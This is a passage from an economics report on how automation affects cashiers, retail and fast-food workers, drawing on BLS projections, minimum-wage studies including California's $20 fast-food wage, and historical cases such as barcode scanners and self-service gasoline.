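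In the German study *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation*, Özgul, Fregin and colleagues (2024) scored occupations separately for exposure to robots, AI and ordinary software. They compared the tasks in each occupation with descriptions of what patented inventions can do. Jobs made up mostly of manual tasks were the most exposed to robots and less exposed to AI than other jobs. As wages rose, exposure to robots fell and exposure to AI increased. Exposure to ordinary software was highest in middle-wage jobs.

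Yet the same study gives the broad group of trade, sales and tourism occupations a low AI score. The study covers work histories from 2012 to 2019, before chatbots were in wide use, and patents describe many kinds of AI besides language models. So whether sales work counts as highly exposed to AI depends on which kind of AI a researcher considers.

The BLS categories are still not a good guide to kiosks. Self-checkout machines and ordering kiosks can replace hours of paid work with a touchscreen, a scanner and ordinary software. A score based on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes would not capture this, nor would a record of chatbot conversations. A voice system that takes drive-through orders might appear in the Claude data, but only if it ran on Claude. The theoretical scores are also based on AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, and most of the five sources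 leave out robots. A fast-food worker can therefore have a low exposure score even in a restaurant where a machine takes half the orders.

### How BLS projects employment

Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projections estimate the number of jobs, so they have to account for consumer demand as well as automation. BLS economists first project the labor force and the whole economy, then the output and employment of each industry, and finally employment in each occupation (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

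In the last step, BLS uses staffing patterns, which are the shares of each industry's jobs that belong to each occupation. It multiplies each industry's projected employment by the occupation's projected share, then adds up the results across industries. Suppose supermarkets employ 1 million people, 30% of them cashiers. If supermarket employment grows by 2% but the share of cashiers falls to 28%, the number of cashiers drops 4.8%, from 300,000 to 285,600. Self-checkout can lower the share of cashiers, while online shopping can reduce both that share and the industry's total employment.

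The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes full employment in 2035, the final year of its 2025–35 projections, so they can show automation changing which jobs people have but not causing mass unemployment. It also assumes that technology and productivity will advance about as fast as they have in the past. If AI raised productivity faster but equally in every industry, the projections would show more output and the same employment. If AI raised productivity more in supermarkets than in hospitals, the mix of jobs would change, but BLS has no data for estimating such differences and does not try to.

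BLS adjusts its projections for individual occupations when it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change, but conservatively. It describes the results as a scenario based on its assumptions, not a forecast, and acknowledges that its methods are unlikely to work if technology advances much faster than before. So the projections are most useful for showing what would happen if the next ten years resembled earlier decades.

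### What BLS projects for 2025–35

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* puts cashiers first, with a projected loss of 200,600 jobs.

| Occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Jobs, 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 3,106,300 | 2,905,700 | −6.5% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | 2,524,100 | −5.3% |
| Supervisors of retail sales workers | 1,419,800 | 1,367,400 | −3.7% |
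| Food preparation workers | 908,500 | 881,300 | −3.0% |
| Retail salespersons | 3,998,100 | 3,984,100 | −0.3% |
| All occupations | 170,280,800 | 176,198,500 | +3.5% |

BLS attributes the fall in cashier jobs to self-checkout and online sales, even though it expects retail sales to rise. For customer service representatives, it expects speech and language software to handle more of the conversations.

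Fast-food and counter workers are absent from the list because BLS expects their numbers to grow. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry*, which uses the same projections, lists their growth as "faster than average". BLS's *Food and Beverage Serving and Related Workers* puts the increase at 233,200 jobs, or 6%, for 2024–34. BLS expects a growing population to eat out and order in more, and more restaurants to open. It also calls these workers "essential to the operation of a food-serving establishment", which is true of the group but doesn't show how many a restaurant needs. Its explanation doesn't mention ordering kiosks.

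The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that hotels and restaurants as a whole will add 607,400 jobs by 2035, a rise of 4.3%, while retail will lose 27,500, or 0.2%. Food service would keep growing as retail shrinks, but the decline in retail jobs would slow sharply. Cashiers lost about 39,000 jobs a year between 2015 and 2025, and BLS projects a loss of about 20,000 a year through 2035. Retail salespersons lost about 715,000 jobs in the past decade and would lose only 14,000 in the next.

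The slowdown is possible, since the number of retail salespersons barely changed between 2024 and 2025 and online shopping can't keep taking customers from stores at the same rate forever. But nothing in BLS's explanation for cashiers suggests that the growth of self-checkout or online shopping is slowing.

The projections can also change considerably from one year to the next. In the 2024–34 round, BLS projected a 10% decline for cashiers, over 100,000 more job losses than in the new projection. O*NET OnLine listed fast-food cooks as in "decline" for 2023–33 but as growing slowly for 2025–35. BLS recommends focusing on the direction and relative size of the projected changes rather than the exact numbers.

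### How earlier projections turned out

BLS has badly overestimated retail employment before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2014) projected that the number of retail salespersons would grow by 434,700 (9.8%) between 2012 and 2022, to 4,881,700. In 2025 there were about 4.0 million, roughly 10% fewer than in 2012. A weak economy was not the cause, since BLS had projected 161.0 million total jobs for 2022 and its *Occupations with the most job growth* shows 167.8 million in 2023.

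The government's projection was closer for fast food. In the 2012–22 round, it was for growth of 14.2%, to 3,391,200 jobs. The occupation now includes counter attendants and had 3,734,100 jobs in 2023. Subtracting roughly half a million attendants leaves about 3.2 million, which is about 5% below the projection and about 9% above the 2012 level. This estimate depends heavily on the number of counter attendants.

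In the early 2010s, BLS expected both retail sales and fast-food jobs to grow, while Frey and Osborne gave the two occupations the same high risk score. Neither predicted that retail sales jobs would decline while fast-food jobs grew. Frey and Osborne's score fits retail sales better, and the BLS projection fits fast food better.

BLS argues that technology usually changes occupations gradually because employers need time to work out how to use it. It cites a 2022 study by Michael Handel, who traced employment in occupations considered at risk from automation. Cashier jobs have declined gradually, by little more than 1% a year over the past decade, but half of telemarketer jobs disappeared in five years.

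Customer service may be another exception. The number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180 in the year to May 2025, nearly as much as the 141,800 decline that BLS now projects over ten years, though the one-year drop could reverse. Employment in the occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI, excluding medical secretaries, fell by 1.6% for the second year in a row, according to the Daily Herald.

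### Could attrition absorb the lost cashier jobs?

A loss of 200,600 jobs over ten years is about 20,000 a year. Over the same period, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects an average of 521,300 cashier openings a year, all to replace people who move to other occupations or leave the labor force. For both figures to hold, about 541,000 cashiers must leave the occupation each year, and employers would replace about 26 of every 27.

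Cashier employment could therefore fall much faster without layoffs. At the pace of the past decade, employers would replace all but about one in 14 of the cashiers who leave. If they stopped hiring cashiers altogether, the occupation would shrink by about 17% in the first year.

An individual store has less room to rely on turnover because its cuts come all at once. A store with 12 cashiers might install self-checkout and want to keep eight. Retail turnover has recently been about 14% a quarter, including people who move to another shop. At that rate the store would lose four cashiers in about eight months, so an employer willing to wait could avoid layoffs. One unwilling to wait might dismiss people or cut everyone's hours by a third. If a store closes, everyone loses their job at once, however high turnover was.

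The number of openings can also make the decline look gentler than it is. A cashier who is fired and becomes a warehouse worker is counted as moving to another occupation, just like one who quits for better pay. People may also keep their jobs longer when there are fewer openings elsewhere, which would slow the attrition stores were relying on.

When employers cut jobs by hiring fewer people instead of laying workers off, the loss falls on people looking for work, including teenagers who want a first job and parents returning after a few years at home. With more than half a million cashier openings a year and a projected 827,400 at fast-food counters, most of them could still find similar work, provided the openings are near where they live.

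## Minimum wage rises as a test of replacing workers with machines

Job counts alone cannot separate the effect of machines from that of online shopping or a shortage of applicants, because all of these changed over the same years. A minimum wage rise helps isolate the effect of machines because it makes cashiers more expensive in one state on a known date, while self-checkout machines cost about the same there as in neighboring states. If employers can replace cashiers with machines, they should do it sooner where the wage went up. Cashier jobs should also fall more than similarly paid jobs that are harder to automate.

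### The wage at which a machine becomes cheaper

*Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs* (Aaronson and Phelan, 2017) presents a simple model in which an employer can use either workers or machines for routine tasks. The machines need some supervision, so an hour of machine work costs *r* + *w*/*C*, where *r* is the machine's hourly cost, *w* is an attendant's hourly wage and *C* is the number of machines one attendant can supervise. The employer switches to machines when that total drops below a cashier's hourly wage.

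Suppose a machine costs $12 for each hour of cashier work it replaces, and one attendant can watch four machines. If cashiers and attendants both earn $15 an hour, using a machine costs $12 + $15/4 = $15.75 an hour, so the employer keeps the cashiers. If both earn $17, using a machine costs $16.25, which is less than a cashier's wage. The costs are equal at a wage of $16. Above that wage, the employer replaces four cashiers, whose jobs are routine, with four machines and one attendant, whose job is nonroutine.

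A higher minimum wage can also reduce employment without any machines. If restaurants raise their prices and customers buy less, they need fewer cooks as well as fewer cashiers. Comparing routine jobs with other low-paid jobs helps separate the two causes, because lower sales should affect both kinds of job, while machines should mainly affect the routine ones. The jobs compared need similar pay because a minimum wage rise has little effect on jobs that pay well above it. Employers might also replace a cashier with a slightly better-paid and more versatile worker, which could look like automation in the job counts.

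### Cashiers and food preparation workers, 1999–2009

Aaronson and Phelan combined O*NET's task descriptions with state job counts from the employer survey now called OEWS. In the Chicago Fed's *Does Automation Always Lead to a Decline in Low-Wage Jobs?* (2019), they report that a 10% rise in the minimum wage was associated with a 2.3% fall in the number of cashiers. They found no discernible change in the number of food preparation workers, who tend to work in similar establishments for comparable pay but spend less of their time on routine mental tasks.

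They found the same pattern across low-wage occupations. In jobs where the share of routine mental tasks was one standard deviation above average, such as hotel desk clerk, a 10% wage rise reduced employment by 0.9% after one year and 1.3% after two. The delay is consistent with employers needing time to buy and install equipment. Jobs heavy in routine manual tasks showed no such loss in this period.

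Total low-wage employment barely changed, because jobs that involve a lot of contact with people grew. Aaronson and Phelan suggest several reasons. Stores may hire people to help customers use new machines, though that need could fade as customers learn. A café that moves ordering to an app can free up space behind the counter, make drinks faster and hire more baristas. Wage rises may also drive labor-intensive firms out of business, and their replacements may use more machines and need a different mix of workers.

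In household survey data from 2003 to 2009, workers in the most routine jobs were only slightly less likely than other low-wage workers to be employed after a minimum wage rise, and they missed part of the wage gain. They lost relatively little by moving from one low-wage job to another, since both jobs had few requirements and the minimum wage limited how far their pay could fall.

Aaronson and Phelan did not observe whether employers adopted machines. They found that moving work abroad could not explain the results, as expected for cashiers. But a store can also cut cashiers by letting lines grow or asking a stocker to cover the register at busy times. The comparison with food preparation workers makes automation a more plausible explanation but does not rule out these alternatives.

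### Wider losses after 2008

Aaronson and Phelan (2024), in *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, repeated the test for the years after the financial crisis. They concluded that automation had sped up and spread to more kinds of routine jobs, and that growth in interpersonal jobs no longer fully offset the losses. The losses were clearest among non-Asian people of color, who lost more routine jobs and gained fewer interpersonal ones.

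Aaronson and Phelan's 2020 draft of the same paper gives estimates for both periods. The table shows the change in employment two years after a 10% minimum wage rise, in the lowest-paid occupations with an unusually high share of each kind of task.

| Type of job | 1999–2009 | 2010–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| High in routine tasks, mental and manual | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| High in interpersonal tasks | −0.1% | +2.4% |

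In the later period, routine manual jobs declined along with routine mental ones. The interpersonal figure for 1999–2009 is close to zero, despite the growth reported earlier, because the draft combines two kinds of interpersonal work and only one grew in that decade.

The acceleration is less certain than it appears in the table. Adjusting for trends that began before the wage rises gives estimated losses in routine jobs of 1.2% and 2.2%, but the second estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from the first.

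The evidence that low-wage jobs were lost overall is also weaker than the evidence that employment shifted between types of job. In the draft's state data, a 10% wage rise reduced employment in the lowest-paid occupations by about 1.8%. But this estimate reflects the end of unusually fast growth in those jobs in the affected states before the rise. In data for metropolitan areas, the overall effect was essentially zero. The draft also found a large overall loss among workers with some college education, who showed no shift from routine to interpersonal jobs. Aaronson and Phelan called this result puzzling and thought automation was probably not the direct cause of the loss.

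By the draft's measures, routine tasks make up 48% of a cashier's work and 30% of a retail salesperson's, while interpersonal tasks make up 38% and 46%. If minimum wage rises lead employers to automate routine work, they should shift employment from cashiering toward sales. Yet sales jobs have declined faster than cashier jobs. The replacement of expensive workers with machines therefore explains the loss of cashier jobs better than the loss of sales jobs.

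### Automatable jobs held by low-skilled workers

In *People versus Machines*, Lordan and Neumark (2018) covered a much longer period, 1980 to 2015, using household survey data. They also inferred automation from the tasks in a job, but measured the share of low-skilled workers' employment in automatable jobs. A $1 rise in the minimum wage, in 2015 dollars, lowered that share by 0.43 percentage points, for example from 30% to 29.57%.

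The automatable share of jobs can fall without anyone losing a job, if employment in other jobs grows. Lordan and Neumark therefore looked at individual workers too. They found that a significant number of people in automatable jobs were unemployed in the period after a minimum wage rise, with larger effects for the oldest and youngest workers, women and Black workers. This result is bleaker than Aaronson and Phelan's, but their study covers a different period and includes many factory workers. In manufacturing, the automatable share fell by 0.99 percentage points, more than twice the average.

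Lordan and Neumark also found some evidence that minimum wage rises improved job opportunities for higher-skilled workers, such as those who might maintain the new machines. A displaced cashier would usually need training to compete for those jobs.

### Touch screens at McDonald's

For *Wages, Minimum Wages, and Price Pass-Through* (2021), Orley Ashenfelter and Štěpán Jurajda had direct data on which restaurants used touch screens. Each year from 2016 to 2020, interviewers phoned most of the roughly 14,000 McDonald's restaurants in the United States and asked about entry-level pay, the price of a Big Mac and, from 2017, whether customers could order on a touch screen. The share of restaurants with touch screens rose from 20% in 2017 to 73% in 2020.

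Restaurants did not add touch screens sooner where the minimum wage went up, which suggests that higher wages did not drive this change. In year-by-year comparisons, restaurants facing wage rises were if anything slightly less likely to add screens, though this estimate is imprecise. Ashenfelter and Jurajda also compared 2010, when they assumed no McDonald's had touch screens, with 2020. The estimated effect of the minimum wage was almost exactly zero, and the margin of error rules out an effect much larger than half a percentage point for a 10% wage rise.

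That is very small compared with a 53-point increase in three years. Even in places with a local minimum wage, which rose on average from $7.90 to $13.90 over the decade, the same margin would allow an effect of only about 3 percentage points.

Raising prices may have made new equipment less urgent for McDonald's restaurants. A 10% minimum wage rise increased the price of a Big Mac by about 1.4%, enough to cover most or all of the added labor cost. Minimum wage rises had no detectable effect on how many McDonald's restaurants opened or closed.

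This is strong evidence of where one chain put its kiosks, but weaker evidence of why. If McDonald's rolled them out nationally because it expected wages to rise across the country, restaurants in low-wage states would have received kiosks too, and a comparison between states would not show the connection. Ashenfelter and Jurajda also did not measure employment, so they would not have detected it if restaurants responded to a wage rise by using their existing kiosks more and scheduling fewer people at the counter.

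By contrast, Aaronson and Phelan's review of research on other firms' equipment spending found that most studies linked minimum wage rises to faster purchases of labor-saving equipment. However, the results were mixed and came disproportionately from China, where detailed company data are available.

### Job losses without machines

*The Effects of Labor Cost Increases on Retail* (Knight and Bart, 2025) studied 52 city and county minimum wage rises between 2019 and 2022, covering both shops and restaurants. It estimated staffing from the number of mobile phones that stayed in a store for at least four hours. The median change was a 1.3% fall, but staffing fell by more than 3.1% in a quarter of cases and rose by more than 2.4% in another quarter. *Minimum Wages and Labor Markets in the Twin Cities* (Karabarbounis, Lise and Nath, 2022) found a larger loss in Minneapolis, where the minimum wage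 rise substantially reduced restaurant and retail employment.

Knight and Bart estimate that each 1% increase in labor costs was associated with about 0.2% less staffing and 0.2% fewer purchases, although the sales estimate is statistically weak. If staffing and sales fall by the same percentage, each sale still takes the same amount of labor, so lower sales could explain the drop in staffing without machines replacing workers.

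### California's $20 fast-food wage

On April 1, 2024, California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. The law, AB 1228, covers chains with 60 or more locations nationwide and exempts some outlets, such as those inside grocery stores. According to *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube 2026), the new minimum is about 77% of the state's median hourly wage and is the highest wage floor for fast-food workers in the country.

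The minimum rose by 25%, but average fast-food pay rose by only 7% to 8% relative to other states. Several large cities already had minimums above $16, and the averages include smaller chains that the law does not cover. Economists agree that pay went up but disagree about the effect on employment.

*Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) found job losses using two government datasets: the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), a near-complete count of jobs based on employers' tax filings, and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), which also track hiring and departures. According to Fortune (2026), the latest paper by Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that the policy raised eligible workers' weekly pay by 11% without reducing employment. They used pay records from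 Glassdoor and Square and phone-location data on workers entering restaurants. *Simply Can't Wait* (Pandit, 2025) also used phone locations but found a large drop in staffing.

| Study | Data | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues, after one year | QCEW | −3% |
| Clemens and colleagues, after one year | QWI | −1.5% |
| Clemens and colleagues, after two years | QCEW and QWI | About −3.5% |
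| Dube, standard comparison | QCEW | About −1.3% |
| Dube, reweighted comparison | QCEW | About −0.3% |
| Reich and Sosinskiy, in Fortune | Glassdoor, Square, phone locations | No fall |
| Pandit | Phone locations | About −8% in on-site staffing |

Dube reports how much employment changes for each 1% change in wages. The table multiplies those figures by his estimated 7% wage increase.

Some of the early disagreement came from data that were later revised. In October 2024, *UC study finds little impact from wage hike* (Roy, 2024) reported the first Berkeley finding, that employment had remained stable. The Berkeley study relied on the monthly payroll survey, according to Pandit. In March 2025, California cut its estimate of limited-service restaurant jobs for December 2024 by 21,500, according to the real-estate news site Connect CRE. Clemens and Dube both use the more complete QCEW, so preliminary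 payroll figures cannot explain why their results differ.

The choice of comparison matters more. In a first version of their work, which they summarized for the Cato Institute, Clemens and his co-authors compared California's fast-food employment with that of the rest of the country and found a 2.7% loss in the year to September 2024. California's fast-food jobs had been growing slightly faster before the law, and assuming that would have continued raises the estimate to 3.2%. Adjusting instead for California's performance in industries with few minimum wage workers gives 3.6%. The middle estimate, 3.2%, amounts to about 18,000 jobs.

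Dube also adjusted for the earlier trend, but did so by giving more weight to states whose fast-food employment had followed a path like California's before the law. Compared with those states, California lost almost no jobs. The dispute is therefore partly about whether California's faster growth would have continued without the law or slowed, as growth may have done in similar states. Across 32 versions of Dube's analysis, the results range from a loss of about 2% to a gain of about 1.8%.

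Clemens and his co-authors estimated that California restaurants with table service also lost 1.55% to 2.75% of their jobs, even though the $20 wage did not apply to them. They suggest that these restaurants had more trouble attracting staff or expected their own minimum wage to rise. Something else may instead have been hurting California restaurants, in which case the law caused less of the fast-food job loss.

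Data covering a longer period strengthen the case for some job loss, since QCEW and QWI give similar estimates after two years. But California had other problems by then. Reich told Fortune that a University of California, Merced study found a 3.1% fall in the state's private-sector employment after the federal government stepped up immigration enforcement. California's fast-food industry relies heavily on immigrants, so enforcement could hurt it more than fast food elsewhere.

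#### Why higher pay might not reduce employment

Reich and his co-authors think fast-food employers have some power to set wages because workers cannot easily find or reach another job. Such employers may keep pay low and accept frequent vacancies. A higher minimum wage then helps them fill jobs and keep workers, which can offset some or all of the pressure to cut staff. Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations*, found this pattern as minimum wages rose toward $15 over seven years, with fewer workers leaving and no loss of fast-food jobs.

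Dube's estimates imply that the share of California fast-food workers leaving their jobs fell by 12% to 29%. Lower turnover saves money on hiring and training, so labor costs rise by less than the wage, and the incentive to replace workers with machines grows by less too. Lower turnover also makes it harder for restaurants to cut staff by not replacing workers who leave.

#### What phone data measure

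Pandit compared fast-food outlets with table-service restaurants and shops in the same counties, leaving out places with local minimum wages. Staffing began to fall after the state announced the law in September 2023, months before the wage took effect. He found no significant change at exempt outlets, such as those in airports and grocery stores, which supports his interpretation.

Pandit's measure counts phones that stay longer than four hours, and the typical fast-food outlet in his data had only around two such visits a week. A worker whose shift shrinks from five hours to three and a half would disappear from the count without losing a job. Northeastern University, his employer, describes the result as fewer workers, fewer hours or a mix of both. Including cuts in hours may explain why his estimate is so much larger than those based on job counts. It is harder to explain why Reich and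 Sosinskiy found no loss using location data from the same company.

### Did kiosks replace California's fast-food workers?

The strongest direct evidence on kiosks comes from restaurant records. UC Santa Cruz's *Exploring the potential impacts of California’s minimum wage for fast food workers* (2026) describes a study in which economics lecturer Stephen Owen and his students interviewed owners and managers representing more than 100 franchise restaurants and reviewed their records. At 18 McDonald's restaurants in the Central Valley, labor hours fell by nearly 12% in the year after the wage rise, equal to 62 full-time jobs. At one group of Burger King restaurants, scheduled shift work fell by more than 21% between October 2023 and October 2024. Every Burger King, McDonald's and Taco Bell franchise in the study had invested in ordering kiosks.

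Owen thinks the wage rise sped up a change already under way. But there was no comparison group, and nearly three-quarters of McDonald's restaurants nationwide had touch screens by 2020, four years before the law. Kiosks already in place cannot alone explain why hours fell in 2024, though managers may have started to rely on them more. Kiosk sellers told Food On Demand, a restaurant trade publication, that their strongest demand was coming from California. They had a commercial interest in saying so, but their claim suggests that some owners bought machines in response to the law.

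Price data suggest a simpler explanation for the job losses, which is that higher prices reduced sales. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that restaurant prices rose 3.3% to 3.6% more in four California metropolitan areas than in 17 areas elsewhere. *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that this fits Clemens and colleagues' estimate of job losses. If a 1% price rise reduces sales by 1%, sales would fall by about 3.5%, roughly as much as employment did, and kiosks would account for little of the job loss.

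The match is only approximate, because the price figures include restaurants with table service and the fall in sales is an assumption. Reich and Sosinskiy estimate that prices rose 1.5%, which would imply a smaller loss of sales and fits their finding of no job loss. Neither side's results suggest that kiosks were a major cause of lower employment.

They could still have changed the mix of tasks workers do. The QCEW and monthly payroll figures count jobs by industry, so they would miss a shift from taking orders to cooking. Aaronson and Phelan designed their comparison of cashiers with food preparation workers to detect this kind of shift, but the California job totals do not allow such a comparison.

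### When machines become cheaper or better

All these studies measure how employers respond to higher wages, but employers may also buy machines because the machines have improved. In the earlier example, machine work cost $15.75 an hour and cashiers earned $15. If the machine's own cost falls from $12 to $11, the total drops to $14.75 and the employer switches without any change in wages. Better software could have the same effect by letting one attendant supervise eight machines instead of four. The total would then fall below $14 an hour, even if the machine's own cost stayed at $12.

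Changes like these reach every state at about the same time, so comparing states largely cancels them out. Aaronson and Phelan's method also deliberately removes national trends in routine work. Yet the price of information technology fell by more than 20% between 2010 and 2018, and touch screens spread through McDonald's almost regardless of local minimum wages. Machines could therefore have large effects even if minimum wage rises have small ones.

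The comparison can also overstate the lasting effect of a wage rise. Suppose one state raises its minimum from $15 to $17 and employers replace their cashiers with machines. Employers in the neighboring state will do the same once the machine's cost falls below $11.25 an hour, even if the wage there stays at $15. A study that ends before then would attribute the lost jobs to the wage rise, although the rise only made them disappear sooner.

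## What earlier technologies did to service jobs

Some earlier technologies spread unevenly enough for researchers to compare places with and without them. Amazon opened warehouses county by county, supermarkets bought barcode scanners store by store, a few states banned self-service gasoline, and telephone companies replaced operators with dials in some cities years before they did in others.

### Online shopping and shop workers' pay

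Amazon had three fulfillment centers, the warehouses that pack and ship online orders, in early 2000 and more than 90 by the end of 2016. A nearby center shortens delivery times, so local shoppers have more reason to buy online once it opens. Chava, Oettl and colleagues (2023), in *Creative Destruction?*, used the openings to estimate what online shopping does to people who work in shops. (They do not name the firm, but they track searches for its Prime service.)

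The researchers used payroll records covering 2.6 million workers at 57 retail firms from 2010 to 2016. They compared workers in counties where a fulfillment center had already opened with workers in counties where one opened later. They did not use the rest of the country for comparison because counties with fulfillment centers are richer and more populous than most.

After an opening, retail workers' income fell by 2.4% on average. Hourly workers lost 2.5%, or about $825 a year, while the estimated loss for salaried staff was smaller and not statistically significant. Hourly wage rates barely changed, so most of the loss came from shorter hours. Workers up to 100 miles away also lost income, but those farther away did not.

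The next table shows which hourly workers lost most. It uses a stricter version of the analysis, which adjusts for changes at each firm and in each region. The average loss in this version is 1.4%.

| Hourly workers | Change in income |
|---|---|
| Under 25 | −2.1% |
| Aged 25–34 | −1.0% |
| Aged 55–64 | −1.6% |
| Over 64 | −3.6% |
| Shortest time with the employer (bottom fifth) | −3.3% |
| Longest time with the employer (top fifth) | −1.1% |
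| Part-time | −2.5% |
| Full-time | About −1.0% |

Men and women had about equal losses. Stores in the same counties sold 4% less and cut their staff by 2.1%. Their chance of closing in a given year, normally 13.6%, rose by about three percentage points. In occupational data, metropolitan areas had fewer retail salespersons and more stock clerks, packers and delivery drivers, which supports the view that online shopping caused much of the national fall in retail sales jobs.

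Pay and store sales had not been falling in these counties before the openings, which suggests that Amazon did not choose places where shops were already losing customers to online shopping. A general local slump is also unlikely to be the cause, because retail workers lost 4.4% relative to hourly workers outside retail in the same county.

The income figures probably understate the harm. They cover only people who held retail jobs both before and after an opening, so they miss anyone who lost a job. Online shopping also affects shops more than 100 miles from a fulfillment center, and comparing near places with far ones leaves out that wider effect. But the sample includes only shops that compete with Amazon's catalog, such as clothing and electronics stores, and not supermarkets, where many cashiers work.

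### Did warehouse jobs make up the loss?

Online retailers also hire people to pack and deliver orders, which may have made up for the losses. Nationally, stockers and hand laborers gained more jobs between 2015 and 2025 than salespersons and cashiers lost. But some of that growth had other causes, and the new jobs may be far from where the old ones were lost.

Estimates of the local effects differ between versions of the fulfillment-center study. The 2022 working paper, *Creative Destruction?* by Chava, Oettl and colleagues, estimated that a county with a new center lost 938 retail jobs per quarter and gained 256 jobs in transport and warehousing and 143 in restaurants. By that estimate, the new jobs replaced about two-fifths of those lost.

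These figures are hard to take literally. An average county with a center had 32,373 retail jobs, so losing 938 every quarter would eliminate about 23% of them in two years. That is much more than a 2.1% staff cut and some extra closures could produce.

The journal version measures the level of employment instead of its growth, and its results differ. In counties with a center, retail employment fell by 0.6% to 2.6%, depending on the sample, though most of these estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Transport and warehousing jobs rose by roughly 14% to 18%, and the gain in restaurant jobs no longer appears. These percentages imply that an average county with a center lost about 200 to 850 retail jobs and gained about 1,600 to 2,200 in transport and warehousing, a net gain.

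Counties within 100 miles did worse, losing 1.1% to 2% of their retail jobs with no gain in warehousing. The study includes about 23 such counties for every county with a center. If each had the 4,664 retail jobs of an average American county, a 1.1% loss would come to nearly 1,200 jobs. Together with the losses in the center's own county, these losses would offset more than half of the warehouse gain under the most favorable estimates and exceed it under the least favorable. The study therefore leaves unclear whether online shopping reduced total employment in the region, but it shows that the gains and losses occurred in different places.

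The people who lost hours at shops may also not have been the ones who got warehouse jobs. After a center opened, shop workers who already relied heavily on credit cards became more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on payments. This happened in the same counties that gained warehouse jobs, which suggests that shop workers could not easily make up their lost hours at the warehouse. A part-time salesperson over 64 may be unable to lift boxes all day, and a student may be unable to work the shifts.

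### Barcode scanners

Before scanners, cashiers read the price on each item and keyed it into the register. A Marsh supermarket in Troy, Ohio, began using the first commercial scanner in June 1974, and more than 10,000 supermarkets had installed scanners by the end of 1984. In *Raising the Barcode Scanner*, Basker (2012) matched a trade group's list of installations with census records of each store's sales and payroll in 1972, 1977 and 1982. Early adopters were larger and more productive than other supermarkets, so Basker compared them only with stores that installed scanners slightly later, in 1983 and 1984.

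Sales per dollar of payroll, the study's measure of productivity, rose by 4.5% on average. Payroll fell by 5.3%, while sales and the number of employees did not detectably change. Employees must therefore have worked fewer hours or earned less per hour on average, but the census records contain no data on hours.

Store managers and newspapers reported that stores with scanners had fewer cashiers on duty at a time. The work also became easier to learn. One manager complained in 1976 that teaching new cashiers to tell apple varieties apart was slow and ineffective, while they memorized product codes quickly. Easier work may have lowered pay. Real hourly wages fell by 16% in food stores between 1983 and 1989, compared with 4% to 6% in clothing and general merchandise stores, which were slower to adopt scanners. But fewer than half of food stores had scanners in those years, and Basker considers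 the wage evidence inconclusive.

Early scanners look like an example of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call so-so technology. Stores paid less in wages without selling more, so there was no productivity effect to create other work in the store. The savings may not even have covered the cost of the scanners. Basker estimates that scanners saved an average store about $36,500 a year in payroll, in 1982 dollars, but the large stores that bought them first paid about $300,000 for a system. At that rate, a large store would need more than eight years to recover its money, and some stores upgraded their scanners within a few years.

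The benefits depended on how many products had barcodes. Stores that earned 70% of their revenue from packaged groceries gained 5.7% in productivity, compared with 1.4% for stores that earned 50%. The gains probably grew as manufacturers printed more barcodes and stores began using scanner data to manage their stock. Basker's data end too early to show how these changes affected employment, or the effect of self-checkout, which relies on the same barcodes.

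Unions also limited the early savings from scanners. They agreed not to block scanners, and in return supermarkets kept price stickers on most products, so workers still had to attach them. By 1989, half of all stores had dropped the stickers.

### Self-service gasoline

Drivers once waited in their cars while an attendant filled the tank, checked the oil and took payment. The share of American gas stations offering self-service rose from 8% in 1972 to 80% by 1997. In *Customer-Employee Substitution*, Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017) used census records of individual stations from 1977 to 1992 to estimate how many attendants self-service replaced.

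New Jersey banned self-service gasoline in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, and a few towns elsewhere also had bans. Cars, fuel prices and payment methods changed in these places much as they did in the rest of the country, but self-service pumps made up less than 5% of all pumps where a ban applied, compared with 70% elsewhere over the same years. This suggests that the bans, rather than a local preference for being served, kept attendants at the pumps.

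The bans show how much the law affected the spread of self-service, but they are not the source of the study's employment estimate. For that, Basker and her co-authors compared stations that sold different amounts of gasoline with and without service, including the same stations in different years. Their basic equation is

*L* = *L*₀ + *a* × (full-service gallons) + *b* × (self-service gallons),

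where *L* is the station's total staff and *L*₀ is the staff it needs for other work, such as running a shop or repairing cars. The ratio *b*/*a* is the share of an attendant's work that remains when drivers pump their own gas. The preferred estimate is about three-quarters. A station selling 700,000 gallons a year would need four attendants with full service and three with self-service.

Other versions of the estimate range from a saving of about 17% to one of just over half. The range is wide partly because the census counted all of a station's employees without recording who worked at the pumps.

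The labor saving was only a quarter because customers still had to pay an employee. Even in 1993, the oil company with the most card readers at its pumps had them in fewer than a quarter of its stations. The saving was probably larger once drivers could pay at the pump, but the data end before then.

Self-service gas pumps were more common where minimum wages were higher, even in comparisons of the same station over time. This fits the idea that employers are more likely to replace workers when labor is expensive, although touch screens at McDonald's did not follow that pattern.

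Drivers paid less if they pumped their own gasoline. In 1982, full-service gasoline cost about 7% more than self-service. By the study's estimates, switching one pump to self-service reduced a station's annual revenue by at least $5,740 (in 1992 dollars) and saved only $1,680 in wages. Basker and colleagues suggest that stations charged more for full service than it cost to provide because some customers would pay extra.

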